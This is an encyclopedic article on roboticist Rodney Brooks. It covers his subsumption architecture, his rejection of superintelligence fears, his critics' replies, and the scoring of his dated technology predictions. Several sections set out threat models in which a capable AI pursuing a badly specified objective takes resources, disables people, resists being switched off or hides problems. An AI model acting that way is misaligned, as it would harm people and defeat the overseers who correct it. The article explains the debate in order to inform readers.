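# Rodney Brooks on AI hype and AI doom, and the record of his dated predictions

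## Brooks and behavior-based robotics, 1984 to 2013

Rodney Brooks (born 1954) is an Australian roboticist, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of the robot companies iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI. He joined the MIT faculty in 1984 and ran its artificial intelligence laboratory from 1997 to 2007, according to MIT CSAIL's page *Rodney Brooks*. Outside robotics he is best known as a skeptic who holds that people overestimate how fast AI and robots will change the world, and that fear of superintelligent machines is misplaced. Since 2018 he has put dates on his forecasts and graded them in public every year.

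Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. People who call AI an existential risk claim that it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, for instance if a superintelligence pursued goals that nobody could correct. Brooks came to these questions after decades of building robots, a career that began with a dispute over how a robot should move through a room.

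### Robots that planned before they moved

In the mid-1980s most researchers split a robot's control into sequential stages. A program turned sensor data into a model of the surroundings, a planner used the model to plan a course of action, and the motors carried it out. The roboticist Gat (1998) recalled in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that a version of this scheme was the dominant view in the AI community when Brooks attacked it.

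The classic example was Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute ran around 1970. Shakey's television camera sent pictures to a separate computer, which turned them into statements of formal logic about the objects in the room. A planning program called STRIPS used those statements to find a sequence of actions that would reach a goal typed on a teletype, and other routines broke each action down into small movements. In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), Brooks argued that Shakey worked only because its builders had engineered its rooms carefully. The rooms were bare except for large blocks and wedges with a different color on each face. Dark rubber baseboards separated the evenly lit walls from a lighter floor, so a simple vision program could find the corners.

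Even in such rooms these robots were extremely slow. One pass through the cycle often took one to five minutes, sometimes more. Most of that time went into perception and building the model rather than planning or acting, as Brooks (1991) pointed out in *Intelligence Without Reason*. The delay mattered because a plan based on the model works only while the room still matches it. Shakey's experimenters sometimes had someone secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours, and the robot could at best register the change later. The Cart, a Stanford robot of the same type, failed when the sun moved, because the shifting shadows confused its estimate of its own position. Researchers had assumed they would solve motionless rooms first and then move on to busy ones. According to Brooks, nobody ever extended any of these early systems that way.

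### The subsumption architecture

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) built a complete control system, from sensors to motors, for each kind of behavior. The usual design divided control into stages, and the robot could not move until all of them worked. Brooks listed eight levels of competence. Level 0 is avoiding contact with objects, level 1 is wandering, and level 2 is exploring by heading for distant places. Levels 3 to 7 are making maps, noticing changes, reasoning about objects, planning changes to the world, and predicting how objects will behave.

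In what Brooks called a subsumption architecture, the builder writes level 0, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. The builder then adds a second layer, level 1, which can read data from level 0 and insert data into it. Level 0 keeps running, with no way to detect the layer above. Brooks chose the name because each new layer subsumes the ones below.

Each layer is a network of small modules. Each module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a short list of states and switches between them when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks had written. The modules run at their own pace and send short messages along fixed wires. They share no memory and do not acknowledge what they receive, so messages often get lost, but this does little harm because newer ones keep coming.

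A higher layer takes control by tapping into a lower layer's wires in two ways. It can *inhibit* a module, so that anything the module sends during a set period is lost, or *suppress* it, replacing the module's usual input with the higher layer's own message. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which each inhibition or suppression lasted two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of Brooks's robots, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to keep control. If it stalled, the lower layer's commands got through again almost at once, and the robot behaved less cleverly but did not freeze.

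### What Allen does when a person steps in its way

Allen was the first robot Brooks built on this plan. It was about 30 inches tall and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. A separate computer did most of the processing. The easiest way to understand the design is to imagine a person stepping into Allen's path with one layer running, then two, then three.

With level 0 alone, Allen stands still in an open space until something comes near. One module treats every sonar echo as a push away from whatever reflected it, with a strength that falls as the square of the distance. Up to a constant, the total push is

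F = −Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

where dᵢ is the distance to the i-th echo and uᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing toward it. A person one meter away therefore counts four times as much as a similar echo from two meters. Once F becomes large enough, a module named Runaway sends a command to turn and roll away. Another module, Collide, checks only the area dead ahead and sends a halt signal if anything is there. So a person who walks up to Allen drives it off, and Brooks reported that two people together could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives.

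Level 1 adds a module that generates a new random heading about every ten seconds. Another module, Avoid, adds this heading to F as one more force and outputs the sum, which suppresses Runaway's command. Now Allen is probably already moving when the person steps out. It swerves and continues in roughly the same direction as before. If the person appears too close for a swerve, Collide still stops the wheels, because level 1 left that part of level 0 unchanged.

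Level 2 picks a distant point and sends headings toward it, which suppress the random ones. These headings also pass through Avoid, so the person deflects the robot just as before. Level 2 receives no message about the person. It adds up how far the wheels have actually turned and rolled, compares the result with the goal and issues a corrected heading, and Allen returns to its course once the way is clear. The program contains no description of a person or plan for getting past one.

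Brooks had little evidence for the design and was open about it. Allen had run for some hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, though he noted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. The stereo vision he intended for level 2 was not ready, so he used a sonar routine instead. Levels 3 to 7 existed only as a list. Even so, Gat credits the design with setting off a "firestorm of interest" in autonomous robots.

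Brooks extended the method from wheeled robots to legged ones with Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing about a kilogram. Its first layer made it stand, and its second made it walk without any sensing. Later layers used force sensors to adjust to rough ground, whiskers to lift the feet over obstacles, and infrared sensors to follow a warm body. The finished network had 57 state machines, none of which modeled the robot's position or computed a path for its body. The walk came from many small links between sensors and motors.

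### Elephants and chess

Brooks drew a general thesis about intelligence from these machines. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* attacks the "symbol system hypothesis", the idea that intelligence consists of operations on symbols that a central reasoner receives from perception. Brooks proposed replacing it with a "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. He wrote that once a builder commits to this, the need for traditional symbols soon fades, because "the world is its own best model". He argued that the world is always up to date and complete, and that the robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

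Herbert, a robot that collected empty soda cans from people's offices, shows what Brooks meant. The part of Herbert's program that detected cans steered the robot until its arm faced a can, but sent the arm no message. The arm's own modules monitored the wheels, and the arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person held out, though nobody had programmed it to do so.

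Brooks backed the thesis with an argument from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while humans have had writing for only some 5,000 years. Moving and sensing took nearly all of that time to evolve, so he reasoned that they must be the hard part, and that language and expert reasoning must be "rather simple" once an animal can move and sense. He acknowledged that the same dates could support the opposite view, that the invention of symbols sped everything up, but he answered that robots built on symbols performed worse than his. That was a fair point about the robots of 1990. But the time an ability took to evolve is weak evidence of its difficulty, since evolution was not directed toward reasoning, which may have come late because it gave earlier animals little advantage.

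A companion paper, "Intelligence Without Representation" (1991), focused on internal models. Brooks held that a complete model of the outside world is impossible to obtain and that a robot can act competently without one. In *New Approaches to Robotics* he defined two terms that underlie much of his later criticism of AI. A *situated* system deals directly with its current surroundings rather than with abstract descriptions. An *embodied* system has a body, and its actions immediately affect what it senses.

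A system can have one of these properties without the other. An airline reservation system is situated, because its answers change with its database from moment to moment, but it has no body. A factory robot that sprays paint is embodied, since it has a body and corrects for gravity. It is not situated, because it goes through the same programmed motions whatever the shape of the object in front of it. Genghis is both situated and embodied, while a program that reasons about an imaginary world of toy blocks, a popular kind in the 1970s, is neither.

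### Kirsh's objection

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh gave the most careful reply in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He took Brooks to be claiming that about 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts, and asked how much a creature without concepts could do.

Kirsh conceded a good deal, including that some tasks that seem to require thought can be done without it. A player can finish a jigsaw puzzle by looking for local fits, because a correctly placed piece never spoils a later move. He also saw that the word "representation" was causing confusion, since on a loose definition the signals in the wires of Brooks's robots are already representations because they vary with things in the world. For Kirsh the real issue was concepts, meaning the ability to pick out a property that several things share and combine it with others in thought, including thoughts about things that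 are absent or have not happened.

Purely reactive behavior works, on his analysis, only where the creature can perceive enough cues from where it stands and where no move does irreversible harm later. He listed five kinds of activity that break these conditions:

- dealing with other agents, whose behavior one has to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers
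- following a recipe or taking advice, which comes from someone else's point of view
- solving problems, like working out how much paper a parcel needs
- creative activity, including most use of language

Making tea for guests involves several of these at once. Pouring and stirring may need no concepts, but the person making the tea also has to count the guests, check that there are enough cups and biscuits, and stack the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlor. They can't work out any of this just from what is in view at the start.

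Kirsh's main doubt is whether layered networks can handle a growing number of tasks. A state machine can store a little about the future, so it can cope when the future follows simply from the present. When the future branches, or the same failure calls for a different remedy each time, the machine needs vastly more states, and the designer has to work out every case beforehand. In Kirsh's view, that only hides the concepts in the designer's head. He has a similar worry about learning, since a hand tuned to the red streak on a Coke can has no way to recognize that a coffee cup poses the same kind of problem. None of this proves that a layered network could never make tea, and Kirsh often says only that it is "hard to see" how one would. But he had identified what Brooks needed to show and had not yet shown with Allen or Genghis.

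### Brooks's answers, and Cog

Brooks had already answered this type of objection in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, without naming Kirsh. Audiences kept telling him that his approach could not scale up to some task X. He replied that nobody faults a medical expert system for failing to climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. He argued that he should be able to advance step by step, as researchers who worked with symbols could. This is a good defense of a research program, but it does not refute Kirsh's point. Brooks granted in the same paper that both camps were relying on hope, and that he did not yet know how to make more than about a dozen behaviors work together. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, he also conceded that nothing built so far came close to what many people dreamed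 of.

Brooks had a better answer in Toto, a robot programmed by his student Maja Matarić. As Toto moved through an office, it assigned each new landmark to an unused group of state machines and linked the groups for neighboring landmarks. When a user pressed a button to choose a destination, activity spread from that landmark's group through the links and steered the robot there. Toto therefore had a map and could plan a route, with no central store of data. But Brooks himself called these groups of machines "representations", and to that extent Toto moved him toward Kirsh's position. The remaining dispute was over how a machine should hold knowledge of places it could not currently sense, and whether Toto's method would also work for guests and teacups.

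In 1993 Brooks skipped the intermediate animals and started on a humanoid. Cog had a head, a torso and two arms, and a large parallel computer to run them. The group wanted to build a general-purpose, dexterous robot and to understand human cognition. Cog was meant to act at human speed so that people could interact with it much as they do with each other. The group still rejected a single internal model and a single center of control. Brooks's 1997 paper *From earwigs to humans* recast Kirsh's title as a plan of work. Cog could eventually track moving objects with its eyes, reach toward them and turn a crank. The experiment might have refuted Kirsh, but Cog never did anything like making tea for guests.

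Brooks nevertheless kept the thesis. In May 2011 he wrote the paper "The Case for Embodied Intelligence", and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that he recently published it in full on his blog.

### From demonstrations to products

Brooks wrote in 1990 that if his robots did not convince the "arm chair philosophers", his engineering would at least change the world they lived in. That year he founded iRobot with his former students Colin Angle and Helen Greiner. Its main success, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, went on sale in 2002. The early models kept no map, but they could clean most of a floor by combining a few simple behaviors, such as spiraling outward, following a wall and turning away after a bump.

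In 2008 Brooks started the company that became Rethink Robotics, to put robots next to people in factories. Baxter, which came out in 2012, had a prominent off switch and two arms that stopped if they touched a person. Early projections put its cost on par with a worker earning four dollars an hour. A more precise one-armed model, Sawyer, followed in 2015. Factories did not buy enough of either, and Rethink closed in October 2018.

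Brooks learned from these businesses that a working demonstration is still a long way from a product. The builders of a demonstration choose the room and stand by to help, while a product has to work in homes and factories its makers have never seen, for owners who will not debug it, at a price they will pay. His own robots are an example. Herbert was taking soda cans off office desks by the end of the 1980s, but iRobot then needed twelve years to bring out the Roomba, which has no arm and cannot pick up objects as Herbert did.

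## Why Brooks rejects fear of superintelligence, and the replies, 2014 to 2017

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that superintelligent machines could be catastrophic. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings to a much larger public. Brooks, then building factory robots at Rethink Robotics, thought the people raising the alarm did not understand how far away such machines were. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which the website Robohub reprinted that November, he told them to relax.

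### What a malevolent machine would need

Brooks's argument began with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples. In 2014 such a network could pick out pictures of cats, or predict from a rising temperature that part of a jet engine was about to fail. Brooks held that it still had no concept of a cat, since it did not know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He also held that deep learning did not give a machine "intent" or any overarching goals, and he did not expect faster computers to provide them.

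Brooks used his own products to show how much was missing. He wrote that the Roomba perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world. When it detects the sound of dirt in its suction system, it circles the spot until the noise drops below a set threshold. But it responds to a person as it would to any other obstacle, and nothing in its program represents people or houses. Baxter, another of his robots, has nothing in its program that links a person in its way with the person who trained it. Brooks saw no easy way to add this knowledge. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down common sense as millions of logical sentences, and no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from them.

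Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need intent, a direct understanding of the world, enough insight into people to outwit them, and dexterous hands or other tools. He thought each of these was much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a century of flight. They did it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling, with some help from greater computing power. He therefore called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might produce an AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

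The premise about hands is the weakest of these. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, listed "armies of robots" among the common misconceptions in a set of slides. He noted that an Internet connection is more than enough to affect humanity, because people already do so with words. Brooks had allowed for this by writing "other tools", but that makes hands unnecessary to his argument, which then depends entirely on how soon a machine could understand the world and the people in it.

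### Whether anyone could know that it was centuries away

Brooks supported his timing by citing a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and the predictions strongly tended to put the date 15 to 25 years after they were made. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess".

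Sotala replied in a comment that this was a curious thing to write just before a confident statement that human-level AI was too distant to worry about. He took his own data to mean that it might come soon or take a very long time, and that nobody should be sure either way. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, quoted the comment in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) and added a comparison with flight. Someone in 1850 who knew about the failed flying machines could reasonably doubt that one would fly within 60 years, but had no good grounds for saying that flight was centuries away. Bensinger allowed that AI researchers might instead be in the position of someone in 1750.

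Russell cited a more dramatic case. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But one famous surprise is little evidence of how often surprises happen. A reader of Brooks's blog later pointed to fusion power, which physicists in the 1950s expected soon but which still had not arrived. Together, the two cases mostly support Sotala.

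His objection succeeds against the argument as Brooks wrote it. The list of missing abilities was good evidence that AGI would not arrive in 2015, but nobody could tell from it whether AGI was forty or four hundred years away because, as Brooks himself kept saying, nobody knew how hard those abilities would be to build.

Bensinger also denied that the worry depends on AGI being near. He called Brooks's point about aircraft and computing power "entirely correct", but thought it applied to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI around 2029 based on exponential trends. In a 2013 survey of the most cited AI researchers, the median estimates were a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. Bostrom was more cautious than Kurzweil and thought the researchers gave too little weight to later dates. His case for starting early did not depend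 on AGI arriving soon. Bensinger illustrated this by saying that if AGI were 200 years away and *safe* AGI 250 years away, the long wait would be no comfort.

Brooks needed a further premise to get from "far off" to "relax", which was that work on safety could wait. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter supported that premise, calling safety research "probably mostly premature" because nobody yet understood how to build such a system. Another also placed AGI in the far future but refused to relax, arguing that some of the work did not depend on knowing the design. Brooks's essay did not address this disagreement about research strategy.

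### Harm without malice

More fundamentally, Brooks's critics objected that he had answered a fear they did not hold. He wrote about AI that would be "intentionally evil to us". MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It could calculate more digits if it had more computers and nobody could interrupt it, so a sufficiently capable version would have reason to take resources and disable people, even if it had no feelings about them.

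Russell made the point most exactly in a comment on *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge, to which Brooks also contributed. Bensinger reprinted the core of the comment. Russell wrote that the danger lies in a machine that is good at making decisions, where "good" means scoring highly on an objective that a human designer wrote. The designer will probably leave out something people care about. If the objective depends on only some of the variables the machine controls, the best solution will often push the others to extreme values.

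A small invented example makes this concrete. A delivery robot has to cross 100 meters at a constant speed of v meters per second, and its motor allows at most 2. The trip takes 100/v seconds. Suppose the robot also does damage equal to v², in arbitrary units, to the floor and whatever is in the way. If the designer tells it only to minimize time, it travels at v = 2, arrives in 50 seconds and does 4 units of damage. Now suppose the designer counts each unit of damage as equal to 25 seconds of delay. The robot then minimizes

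C(v) = 100/v + 25v²

The slope of this function is −100/v² + 50v, which is zero when v³ = 2, so v is about 1.26. The trip takes about 79 seconds and the damage falls to about 1.6.

Neither robot is hostile. The first does more damage because its calculation leaves damage out, and a better motor makes this worse. With a top speed of 10, it would do 100 units of damage, while the second robot would still travel at 1.26. Including damage in the calculation is not enough if its weight is too low. If the designer weights each unit of damage at less than 6.25 seconds instead of 25, the best speed is still the maximum of 2, as if damage had no weight.

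Brooks offered the Roomba's ignorance of people as a reason for calm. That reasoning holds for a small vacuum cleaner, but Russell worries about far more capable machines whose objectives leave people out.

The delivery robot example covers only half of Russell's argument, because anyone can switch the robot off. Russell also claimed that a sufficiently capable system will act to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Whether real systems would do this was an open question in 2014, and much of the case for an existential risk depends on it. The real accident that Bensinger cited was caused by trading software at Knight Capital, which lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Nobody had programmed the software to be malicious, but it also did nothing to stop its owners from intervening.

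### The seven sins

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015), Brooks argued that intelligent people kept getting AI wrong because they inferred broad competence from performance on one task, a habit that works well with people. Someone who can label a photograph "baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby and knows roughly how to hold it. The image-labeling programs of the time could do neither, and might have labeled a collage of scrambled baby parts "baby". He compared expecting such programs to lead to runaway AI with seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting a warp drive.

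In a long essay on his blog, Brooks (2017) expanded this into a list of seven mistakes. *MIT Technology Review* published a version that October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. Five of the seven are mainly about how fast AI will improve and spread.

- **Over- and underestimating.** The futurist Roy Amara observed that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The US military began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely and nearly canceled the program several times. GPS now synchronizes power grids and guides the planting of seed. Brooks expected AI to follow the same course, with a very long "long run".
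- **Performance taken for competence.** This is the 2015 argument again, now with a program that recognizes people playing Frisbee but cannot say whether a person can eat one. A reader objected that toddlers also use labels they barely understand. Brooks answered that he meant the assumptions people make about adults.
- **Suitcase words.** Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, used this term for words that pack in many meanings. "Learn" covers both picking up chopsticks and memorizing a tune, so a headline about a machine that learns suggests far more than the machine can do.
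- **Exponentials.** A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and 160 in 2007, doubling every year. On that trend the 2017 model would have held about 160,000. The top iPhone that year held 256, because customers had room for all their music and stopped asking for more. Brooks considered the success of deep learning an isolated event, thirty years in the making, with no law behind it to promise another.
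- **Speed of deployment.** Brooks still saw factories running Windows 3.0, released in 1990, and new plants using controllers that imitate electrical relays. He therefore expected people to be "worrying about physical wiring for decades to come", and this sin led directly to the dated predictions he published three months later.

These warnings against hasty forecasts are sound, and they apply to confident pessimists too. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) points out that someone on a seemingly exponential curve cannot tell in advance whether it will level off. Brooks's argument about slow deployment applies to fewer cases than he claimed. Old wiring would slow an AI that needed to take over factories, but not one that worked through the Internet and the people on it.

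### Magic

The other two sins directly concern the risk of catastrophe. Brooks told a reader that a TED talk on AI by the writer Sam Harris had partly inspired both. He had argued with Harris before the talk and noted six errors while listening to it.

To explain "imagining magic", Brooks pictured handing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton would see it glow, play church music and show him the pages of his own *Principia*, but without knowing how it worked, he could not know its limits. He might suppose it could run forever without recharging, or turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people made the same mistake in debates about superintelligence. When he doubted that an AI could do something, they told him he did not understand how powerful it would be, and no evidence could refute that.

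This is a fair objection to anyone who answers every difficulty by making the imaginary machine smarter. But Newton would underestimate the phone in some ways and overestimate it in others. Brooks also asked whether Newton would guess that it could reach someone anywhere in the world instantly, and Newton probably would not. People who cannot know the limits of a future technology have no basis for assuming that those limits are low.

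Brooks added that nothing in the universe is without limit. That is true, but the danger Russell described does not require unlimited power. The delivery robot, for example, has a limited speed and does the most harm when it reaches that limit.

A reader objected that one could dismiss global warming the same way. Brooks answered that there was data for warming and "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible. He had a point about the evidence, but it is harder to see why machines could not surpass human ability, since he accepted in the same essay that AGI was possible in principle and had written in 2015 that chess programs running on laptops outranked every human player in history.

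### Hollywood scenarios and gradual adaptation

The sixth sin is to imagine today's world with only one new invention added. In *Blade Runner*, for example, a detective calls a nearly human robot from a pay phone. Brooks thought many AI pessimists made this mistake by picturing a superintelligence arriving in a world with no experience of lesser ones. He wrote that merely annoying machines would come first, then "the really grumpy machines", then belligerent ones, all before any truly evil machine. People would adjust the machines and their surroundings along the way.

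This is his best argument about risk, because it would hold even if AGI came fairly soon. Most technologies have become safer in roughly this way. As a reply to Russell, however, it assumes that problems appear early, and those caused by a badly specified objective may not. Suppose the delivery robot's first motor allows only 1 meter per second. Both versions of the program then drive at that speed and do 1 unit of damage, so no test of their behavior can tell them apart. They behave differently only once the motor can exceed 1.26 meters per second. Unlike grumpiness, which is easy to notice, a missing term in an objective can look like good behavior until the machine becomes more capable.

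Gradual adaptation could still work. Someone would see the faster robot breaking things, and the designer would add the missing term. Brooks's picture holds if the early failures are visible and small enough to repair, and if the machines let people correct them. But capability could rise too fast for anyone to respond, as Bostrom expected after the first AGI, or a system could learn to hide the problem. Brooks's seventh sin gives some reason to expect slow change in the physical world. Neither side had much evidence in 2017 about how advanced software agents would behave, which is why the misconduct of such agents in 2026 matters to this dispute.

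The adaptation in Brooks's account also depends on people who look for trouble before it becomes serious, yet he tended to describe such people as fearmongers.

### Russell's reply on paper clips

Brooks aimed one passage of the 2017 essay at Russell without naming him. Russell had written that a machine told only to maximize paper clips might invent incredible technologies and turn everything within reach into paper clips, but that its decisions would still be "just plain dumb". Brooks replied that no such program could exist. He argued that a machine clever enough to subvert human society for a goal that people had set would understand that it was causing them problems.

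Russell answered two years later in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*. He agreed that the machine might well know about the problems. But if the designer left them out of the objective, he wrote, "They are none of its concern." Improving a self-driving car's driving does not make it refuse to go to certain addresses. Similarly, the delivery robot could predict exactly what damage it would do and still choose full speed if its objective includes only time.

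Russell is right on that point, because knowing what people want is different from acting on it. A more defensible version of Brooks's claim is that engineers able to build a machine with such a deep understanding of people would also manage to make it act on that understanding. This may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering, and Brooks gave little support for it beyond calling the alternative "just plain dumb".

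Brooks did argue against Russell's remedy, which was for researchers to work toward mathematical proof that an AI's goals match human values. He called this a vain hope, since large teams working for years could not prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years with "not a single theorem about horses". His doubt about proof is reasonable, but the horse comparison is weaker because people could always out-plan a horse. And if researchers can't get such a proof, it is harder for them to rule out a dangerous system.

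### The harms Brooks takes seriously

Brooks did think software could go wrong and hurt people. He conceded that versions of the misaligned-values worry "could be" true, and gave the example of advertising systems that keep showing him flights to a city after he has bought his ticket. He blamed this on poorly designed evaluation functions, which is Russell's problem on a very small scale. He also praised the AI researcher Oren Etzioni for "rather sensible" ideas about regulating how people deploy AI, but rejected calls to regulate research. He treated military robots as a separate issue and said many of the arguments about them were misguided.

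In the comments, a reader argued that waiting for some leap in machine intelligence distracts people from what much simpler programs already do. He mentioned bots that spread fake news and send death threats, and police who can track anyone with a cell phone. Brooks told him he was "right on the mark".

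## The dated predictions and their grading, 2018 to 2026

Three months after the essay on the seven sins, Brooks (2018) published *My Dated Predictions*. He complained that pundits, himself included, could say what they liked about AI because nobody held them accountable. So he attached dates to his forecasts, up to 1 January 2050, a few days after his 95th birthday, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until then.

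The post has three tables with 43 rows on self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. NET 2027 ("no earlier than") means an event will not happen before 2027. BY 2027 means it will have happened by the end of that year. NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. A few rows have both a NET and a BY date, which together make a window. For driverless cars, Brooks added that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations.

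Each January Brooks copies out the tables and adds comments. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) explained the colors. Green means he was right, red means he was too pessimistic because the event came sooner than he predicted, and blue means he was too optimistic. A green NET ("no earlier than") date can later turn pale blue if the event still has not happened years later. He had five green dates in that scorecard and 14 in the 2023 scorecard (Brooks, 2023).

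### How Brooks chose the dates

Brooks began by asking how much of a technology already existed. He called electric cars easy because they have the same brakes, seats and windows as cars that companies have mass-produced for a century. He also called reusable rockets easy because they drew on engines and landing methods that went back decades. A hyperloop, which would send passengers through a tube at hundreds of miles an hour, needed new seals, life support, stations and rescue procedures, and nobody had demonstrated any of them. He marked it NIML ("not in my lifetime"), and in January 2024 he graded that prediction correct 26 years early because no company was still working on a hyperloop.

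Even a finished technology can spread slowly. Engineers defined a new internet addressing system, IPv6, by 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses. At the end of 2017, IPv6 carried between 2 and 20 percent of traffic, depending on the kind of traffic. Brooks admitted that his rules of thumb would have led him to predict universal adoption by about 2010.

Brooks laid out the fuller theory, which extends his seventh sin, only in August 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026). He separates the time scales of research, hype, deployment at scale and the reshaping of the economy, and blames many bad forecasts on people who mistake the speed of one for the speed of another.

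A research idea usually needs ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and some need far longer. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, the version used in today's networks dates from 1960, and neural networks became the dominant method for labeling images only in 2012. Once an idea works, improvements may arrive every six months for a while, and the change can seem dramatic. Hype can spread even faster. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses in mid-2025, and a year later he could hardly find a bus without one.

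Brooks thinks software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, even though extra copies cost nothing, because businesses wait to see how it works for others or don't want to change their habits. Linux, for example, appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. Hardware takes longer. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, and he first rode in a forerunner of today's robotaxis in 2012.

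Self-driving cars fit this account well, but the twenty-year figure for software is less well supported. Huge numbers of people were using ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022, since they could use it in browsers they already had. Brooks can fairly answer that chatting with a program is not the same as rebuilding a business around it. But then whether the figure holds depends largely on what a forecaster means by "deployed", and his grading has the same problem.

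### Electric cars, Mars and the next big thing

Brooks's prediction about electric cars was one of his clearest successes. In 2018 he wrote that fully battery-powered cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027, and some readers took offense at his pessimism. The share was 5.3 percent in early 2022. According to Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, it reached a record 10.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers rushed to claim a federal tax credit before it ended, but was under 8.5 percent for the whole year. Norway, which taxes gasoline cars heavily, reached 89 percent in 2024, so the American share depends on policy as well as on how fast the technology spreads.

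SpaceX had said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022. Brooks doubled the wait and predicted no earlier than (NET) 2026. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) said this prediction had held, since no ship had left in time to arrive in 2025. He thought even 2026 had been far too optimistic. He had predicted NET 2032 for people on Mars, and he now doubts that anyone will land there before 2040.

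His most clearly wrong prediction about AI was also too optimistic. He expected companies to deploy a conversational agent by 2025 that could keep track of long-term context and avoid falling into recognizable patterns. He thought the agent would spread quickly because people already had smart speakers at home. In January 2024 he gave ChatGPT half credit because it avoided the patterns but remembered only the recent text of a conversation. Two years later he judged his prediction too optimistic and wrote that an LLM would need some kind of memory for past episodes. A more lenient judge might have counted the prediction as correct, since several commercial chatbots kept notes on their users between conversations by 2025.

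Brooks graded himself more generously on his prediction that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He had also predicted that researchers were already working on it and had published papers about it. In January 2024 he identified it as large language models (LLMs), whose key paper, "Attention Is All You Need", had appeared in June 2017. He grants that he had no idea it would be LLMs and that he was lucky with the year.

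The good grade Brooks gave himself after ChatGPT arrived is questionable because LLMs are deep learning. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) had looked at the candidates, including the transformer networks behind LLMs, and found that they all seemed to derive from deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else came, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade". He also thought these language models were nowhere near as important as people imagined.

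Brooks can partly defend the prediction with what he wrote in 2018. When a reader called Yann objected that deep learning was not going away, Brooks replied that he meant only that its hype would burst and that AI would have "a new poster child" within a few years. LLMs fit that description. But on this reading he forecast a change of fashion in a field where he had watched fashions change for forty years, so the prediction shows little about whether he understood where the technology was going.

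### Mice, dogs and six-year-olds

The tables have no row for AGI. Brooks wrote in 2018 that general intelligence was not about to appear and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time". He estimated that the field was less than 1 percent of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, and apologized for making up the number.

The nearest rows compare machines with living things, and all are still open. Brooks wrote NET 2030 for an AI system with "an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse, meaning that no day would repeat another. He wrote NET 2048 for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. He wrote NIML for a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of human existence as a six-year-old understands it.

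These rows are the most relevant to the dispute about superintelligence and the hardest to grade. Brooks noted that he would need a whole new blog post to explain the prediction about the mouse. A reader named Tony thought robots could give people something like the experience of a pet within five years, since a robot only has to *seem* like a dog. Brooks replied by describing how well dogs use their paws and mouths, but did not specify what would count as seeming like one.

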